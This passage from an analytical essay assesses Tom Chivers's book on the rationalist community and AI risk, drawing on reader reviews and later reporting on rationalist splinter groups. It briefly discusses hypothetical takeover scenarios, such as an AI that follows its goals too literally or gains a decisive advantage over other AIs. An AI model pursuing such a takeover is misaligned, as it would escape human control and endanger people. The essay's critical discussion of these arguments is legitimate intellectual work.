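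It also makes more pressing a question one reader raised in February 2021, about what MIRI had produced and how other scientists rated it. The reader, who sympathised with the rationalists, had enjoyed the book but began to wonder whether that was only because Chivers had been nice about them. The reader found no answer. The book has a chapter called "What are they doing to stop the AI apocalypse?", but it is only nine pages long, according to the Barnes & Noble contents list. Aaronson's review offers a little outside opinion. He had begun to find some of the research papers on AI risk interesting, and his former student Paul Christiano had left quantum computing for the field, but he didn't assess MIRI's contribution to it.

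The contents list gives some support to Tessa's complaint that critiques of AI risk got "too little intellectual screentime". The part that sets out the argument for AI risk has 15 chapters and 84 pages, and no chapter title in the book refers to people who doubt it. Chivers devotes 14 pages to whether the rationalists are a cult. Chapter titles are a crude measure, since he could discuss Brooks or other doubters within a chapter. But Rachel, who thought the book balanced and fair, also found him "a little... undemanding", writing that he summarised the rationalists and their usual detractors without adding criticisms of his own.

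### The steps he passes over

A reader said in October 2022 that Chivers often failed to point out the "cruxes", the places where a person might reasonably stop accepting the argument. Elsewhere, the reader said, he would discuss an objection, say there were good arguments on both sides, and conclude that the problem probably deserved some resources in case the rationalists were right. The orthogonality thesis is one such crux. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested that a superintelligence might consist of many parts that have to cooperate, and that something like ethics could emerge among them. That is speculative, but anyone who believes it can accept most of Part 2 and still reject the conclusion.

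McCluskey found a larger gap. He thought Chivers came very close to covering everything from Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a layman can follow, but gave only "vague hints" about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. The whole argument depends on this point. If several companies have AIs of similar strength, one that starts turning the world into paperclips will run into others that would use the steel for something else, and some of those may still be working for people. Many leading rationalists reply that the first AI past some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, will gain a decisive advantage. Foom would explain how, because an AI that improves itself in days could turn a lead of a few weeks into an enormous one. McCluskey called the claim of a decisive advantage controversial, and thought it might be correct even without foom.

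McCluskey also doubted the Odysseus example, because the Sirens might not have changed what Odysseus fundamentally wanted, only deceived him about what would happen if he steered towards them. People easily confuse their ultimate goals with the means to them. Someone who gives up chess for tennis may still have the same ultimate goal, which is to enjoy himself, whereas a machine built only to win at chess has no further goal. McCluskey therefore thought the chess example worked for a simple AI, but that Chivers only partly succeeded in extending it to a mind with complicated, human-like goals.

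Gavin wanted some mathematics, or at least a diagram. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the program to score higher. The reward function and the optimiser are separate modules, so an engineer can replace one and keep the other. Gavin thought that anyone who had seen this would find one of the key premises easy, presumably orthogonality. The separation does show that a powerful optimiser can work towards a stupid target, but not whether companies would build one.

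Even without the diagram, Chivers got the argument across to some readers who rejected it. Ostap had thought the rationalists were afraid of a conscious machine that would rebel. He learned from the book that they feared a machine that follows its instructions too literally, which he found "even more far-fetched".

### After 2019

AI can now do far more than the chess and medical scans that Poole had in mind in 2019. "These models are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities," Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same month, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that, after Jacob Coxon posted about his resignation from Anthropic, millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or sometimes far higher. Brooks's remark about who worries is also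 outdated, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

Chivers was right to take AI risk seriously when many journalists didn't, but he could still have weighed the arguments poorly. Progress in AI mostly affects the first number in his estimate, the chance that AGI arrives. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent only moves the result from 13.6 to 17 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about the second number, the chance that AGI is catastrophic, and progress in AI doesn't by itself establish what that should be. Axios noted that there is still no scientific way to determine the odds. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, have since made the case in their own book, and a December 2025 review in Lawfare judged its central thesis unproven.

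About a year and a half after his book came out, Chivers still thought the danger plausible and was glad that some people were working on it. He gave his own money to GiveWell, for work against malaria and parasitic worms, because he didn't think his money would make a difference to large research institutes. He also wondered whether AI safety was a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it looks like a good bet. That is an odd worry for someone whose estimate was 14 per cent, or even 1 per cent after the tenfold discount, and it may mean that he never entirely believed his own number.

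## Was Chivers too close to the people he described?

On Goodreads in October 2019, Tom H. called the book "deeply uncritical" and "half science reporting, half fan letter". He thought Chivers had wanted to write about some bloggers he admired, and had built the book around AI because few people would read about an internet subculture of a few thousand. Tom H. admitted that he disliked the rationalists.

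Tom H. also objected to Chivers's choice of questions. Chivers spends a lot of time on whether polyamory makes the rationalists a "sex cult", which Tom H. thought was a red herring. He wanted more on why the rationalists' reasoning so often leads to conclusions they already preferred, and on whether it is good to ignore politeness and state the facts as one sees them. These questions are harder for the rationalists, because a community that isn't a cult could still reason its way to the conclusions it wants.

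Some of Chivers's own remarks support the charge. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, he wrote that he loved the community, though he was "not really part of it", and that he really liked MIRI. When someone asked what he would add to the book if he rewrote it, he could think only of a chapter on Occam's razor that he had cut. He has said that when he disagrees with Paul Crowley or Anna Salamon, his first reaction is to think he is probably wrong. Crowley had looked after him at rationalist meetings, and Salamon had led him through the internal double crux. A reporter who defers to his most helpful sources will probably miss problems that they haven't noticed, even if they are honest with him.

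Terry Pratchett once told Chivers that he was "far too nice to be a journalist", but Chivers could be harsh when he wanted to be. He told the forum that when he wrote about charities promoting quack treatments for autism, he intended to damage them. He was gentle with the rationalists because he thought they deserved it. The charge against him is really that he hadn't looked hard enough at them to know whether they did.

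### The missing hostile review

Tom H. contrasted the book with Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a hostile study of Yudkowsky and two neoreactionary thinkers. He thought neither author put aside their existing opinion of the rationalists, but that Sandifer at least had an argument. Even readers who found her unfair, he thought, would come across new ideas in her book.

Sandifer's hostility is unusual and rather cheerful. In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, she describes Yudkowsky as the leader of "a totally amazeballs cult" and as a "wonderful nutjob". She is also careful about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, pointing out that it did not frighten large numbers of people and that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in it. According to Dan Elton, Chivers likewise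 thought the media had treated the rationalists unfairly over the Basilisk.

David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and longtime critic of the rationalists, was a volunteer copyeditor on Sandifer's book, according to an interview with him in Eruditorum Press (2016). The blogger TracingWoodgrains, who acknowledges having strong opinions about Gerard, says he did a remarkable amount behind the scenes to shape the rationalists' public image. The Reddit forum SneerClub mocked the rationalists for what one post called their "bad philosophy, science, and politics" (*r/SneerClub archives*).

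None of these critics seems to have written a long, well-informed attack on Chivers, though any of them could have. Most of the hostile criticism came from ordinary readers, who wrote a few paragraphs each. Matt thought Chivers was sometimes too eager to go along with the rationalists' oddities, but added that criticism of them was easy to find elsewhere, so "maybe that's for the best". On the reading site StoryGraph, topperfalkon gave the book four stars and called its introduction to the rationalists "largely sympathetic". A reader in October 2022 wished that the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus had written the book instead. Although these readers could tell that Chivers had been kind, most of them couldn't have known what he had missed.

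### Aaronson's defence

About three weeks before Tom H. made the charge, Scott Aaronson wrote that he expected critics to say a closet rationalist couldn't write about the community with detachment. He replied that a book turns out like this when its author treats rationalists as very smart people he might learn from, "rather than as monkeys in a zoo". He added that Chivers also kept challenging the rationalists, who "positively relish" being challenged.

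This is a good defence of how Chivers handled ideas. Rationalists argue about AI for fun, so they would welcome a visitor who wanted to join in. They might be less pleased by questions about how the community had dealt with a complaint against one of their friends.

Aaronson also had a personal interest, because Chivers defends him in the book. In late 2014, readers of Aaronson's blog were discussing feminism and sexual harassment. In what became known as Comment 171, Aaronson wrote that as a teenager and young man he had been terrified that women would think him a creep if they knew he was attracted to them. He said feminist books and workshops on preventing sexual harassment had contributed to the fear. He had constant suicidal thoughts and begged a psychiatrist for drugs to chemically castrate him. He saw nothing of himself in feminist articles about privileged male nerds, and put his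 support for feminism at "only" 97 per cent.

Several feminist bloggers attacked him for it, and Scott Alexander defended him in a furious 10,000-word post. Alexander argued that privilege isn't a single scale, because society can make both many women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways.

Chivers calls the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet" and finds it weird that the bloggers picked on it. In the passage Aaronson reprints from the book, Chivers quotes only one critic, who called the comment "a yalp of entitlement" and mocked Aaronson for wanting women to comfort him. That was cruel, and readers will easily side against it. A calmer critic could have accepted that Aaronson had suffered terribly and still said that men had advantages in computer science, where they held most of the jobs.

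Aaronson listed the affair first among his reasons for moving closer to the rationalists. He wrote that he learned nothing from it about the danger from AI, but he did learn who his friends were. In *De-sneering my life*, he also wrote that his online attackers come across as "angry, depressed, pathetic". His review may still be right, but he was judging the fairness of a journalist who had taken his side in a very painful public quarrel.

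### The cult question

Chivers concludes that the rationalists are not a cult. Elton thought Chivers handled the question particularly well, and reports that Chivers relied on Alexander's idea of the noncentral fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they condemn something because it technically belongs to a category, even though it lacks the features that make the category bad.

Ziqin Ng, another Goodreads reviewer, explained it with the example of someone who opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law when he protested against segregation, so it is no use denying that he was a criminal. It is better to ask why people disapprove of criminals. They are thinking of someone greedy who preys on the innocent, and King wasn't like that.

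The argument works for cults up to a point. Rationalists have a revered founder, a belief that the world may end soon, and some unusual living arrangements. But people fear cults mainly because cults exploit their members, cut them off from their families and make it hard to leave. If the rationalists do none of this, it hardly matters whether they technically count as a cult. Someone still has to find out whether they do any of it, and the best people to ask would be former members, especially unhappy ones. Chivers also relied on a rationalist's idea to clear the rationalists, much as Tom H. said he did with objections to AI risk.

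Chivers did speak to people who thought the community was a cult, including Gerard and Andrew Sabisky, who was briefly an adviser in Downing Street in 2020. In Gavin's summary, Gerard called it a "money-spinning cult" and Sabisky called it a "sex cult". Gavin thought both arguments were so obviously poor that readers would see the prejudice behind them. He meant this to be reassuring, but if he was right, these critics made the charge too easy for Chivers to reject. A former member who had been lonely, frightened or short of money would have been harder to answer.

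Gavin had a statistical argument of his own. He supposed that LessWrong had about 100,000 visitors a month, that 1 per cent of people are sociopaths and that 99 per cent of visitors never comment:

$$100{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=10$$

Ten sociopaths commenting each month would be enough to make any site look sinister to a reporter who collected their comments. Rationalists call this the Chinese robber fallacy, in which someone makes a large group seem evil by listing its worst members, even if they are no more common there than elsewhere. Gavin was satisfied that the "dark side" in Part 7 was just the dark side of the world. But his calculation assumes that LessWrong attracts sociopaths at the normal rate, which is what he needed to show. To test that assumption, someone would have to count the cases of harm and compare them with those in a similar community.

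Chivers's answer didn't settle the matter for everyone who liked the book. Meagan Houle, who found the rationalists fascinating, described them as people "who may or may not be in a cult".

### Feminism and neoreaction

Chivers gives feminism six pages and neoreaction five. One of the people who ran LessWrong thought both chapters were basically sensible, but said they give more or less the defence Alexander would.

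Besides Comment 171, the feminism chapter covers Alexander's argument that there are so few women programmers because men and women differ on average in their interests. It also covers James Damore, an engineer Google fired in 2017 after he made a similar argument in an internal memo. In December 2019, a Goodreads reader who otherwise thought the book a good exposition objected to this part. The reader said Chivers wrote that the memo wasn't so bad and insinuated that the people appalled by it were responsible for Damore's turn to the alt-right, a far-right movement that grew up online.

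The person from LessWrong said the same part was about an overreaction to Damore. The sympathetic reader of February 2021, who mostly agreed with Chivers, also said he took the community's side. All three readers thought Chivers had defended Damore, though they disagreed about whether he was right, so the chapter is probably one-sided. He was entitled to defend the memo, but six pages leave very little room for the evidence against Alexander's explanation, such as research on how women are treated in technology companies.

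This last reader worried about having enjoyed the book only for its kindness, and suspected that Chivers had written it out of a wish to be kind. The reader also felt uneasy about giving it to newcomers.

In the chapter on neoreaction, Chivers mentions Mencius Moldbug, the movement's best-known writer, who posted on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. In Aaronson's summary, misogynists and white nationalists found that people on rationalist forums would debate them politely, while most other sites banned them, so they gathered there and the rationalists' reputation suffered. Aaronson added that many rationalists want open borders and massive aid to poor countries, and that Alexander and Yudkowsky had strongly condemned Donald Trump.

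This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that most rationalists are on the far right, but Sandifer makes a different accusation. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) reprints her list of what any good overview of Alexander needs to say, including her claims that his circle tolerates racist pseudoscience, that white supremacists exploit this, and that his blog has become a good place for them to recruit. She warns that an overview that isn't clear about these points will probably help the recruiters by sending curious readers to the community. Sandifer was writing about coverage of Alexander in general and wasn't reviewing Chivers. Still, the explanation Aaronson found in the book covers only why the far right came to these forums, and if Sandifer is right, it also matters whom they persuaded there.

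In Book and Sword's *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023), a historian of the ancient world finds much of the criticism of the community hyperbolic and too personal, but also argues that some of the community's major figures have themselves endorsed a racial hierarchy of intelligence. If so, Chivers was wrong to put so much of the blame on comment sections. However, several of the historian's examples come from 2024 and 2025, so Chivers couldn't have known about them when he wrote the book.

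### What came out later

The most useful later evidence on the cult question is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk* magazine, August 2025). Brennan, a rationalist, spoke to ten people connected with troubled groups and to others who knew the community's early history. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. The most notorious are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths.

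Leverage Research, another of the groups, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and some spent many hours at a time analysing each other's minds. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from person to person. Over time many came to think the occult was real, and the organisation broke into factions that fought each other with rituals.

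Brennan still found the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", and thought Yudkowsky had little interest in running a cult, since he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. Chivers reached a similar conclusion. A community can be mostly healthy and still produce several dangerous groups. If there were 5,000 rationalists and six such groups of 20, about 98 per cent of rationalists would never have joined one.

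Brennan also argues that the groups went wrong largely because of their beliefs, some of which came from the wider community. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it. That is dangerous if the belief is wrong. The Zizians had argued for years that one should always escalate when threatened, and Brennan thinks this is the real reason they became violent. The fear that AI will soon kill everyone adds to the danger, because it can make almost any sacrifice seem reasonable. Chivers explains many of the community's ideas clearly, but on Aaronson's account he was mainly interested in whether they were true. He also needed to ask how believing them completely affected people.

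Chivers had at least one clue, since Alexander tells him, in a passage Henne quotes, that the community had become an awkward mixture of successful Google engineers and "confused 140-IQ autistic 14-year-olds" who had decided it was their tribe. Brennan found that most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions, for example because they were ill, traumatised or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. Some of them could easily have started out like the teenagers Alexander described.

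Aaronson had answered the cult charge by pointing to Alexander's constant doubts and self-deprecating humour, which made him "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". But Brennan's interviewees said no single person was to blame for what happened at Leverage. A modest, likeable figurehead does little to protect people from harm that starts among the members.

Later reporting on CFAR is more favorable to Chivers. His tearful exercise with Salamon may have alarmed some readers. According to Brennan, CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching and therapy, but it didn't hold eight-hour sessions. It mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and tried to drop those that didn't seem to help.

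Nobody can blame Chivers for not predicting the killings, which Read's *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* dates to 2022 and later. Leverage is a harder case, because it was already operating in the Bay Area when he did his research there. But it was so secretive that its own teams often didn't know what the others were doing, and Chivers had trouble getting interviews even with people who had nothing to hide. Gavin, Aaronson and McCluskey don't mention Leverage in their reviews. McCluskey was an insider, so Chivers, as a visitor, could hardly have been expected to see the problem more clearly.

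It is also unclear whether rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since abuse and murder happen everywhere but get more attention when a strange philosophy is involved. Nobody seems to have made the comparison, so Gavin could still be right about the world at large.

Brennan was much closer to the rationalists than Chivers. Brennan's interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Yet Brennan wrote the more critical account, because people who had been in the troubled groups were willing to talk to someone they knew. Chivers trusted much of what the rationalists told him because he liked them, and he probably didn't know them well enough to hear from the people they had hurt.
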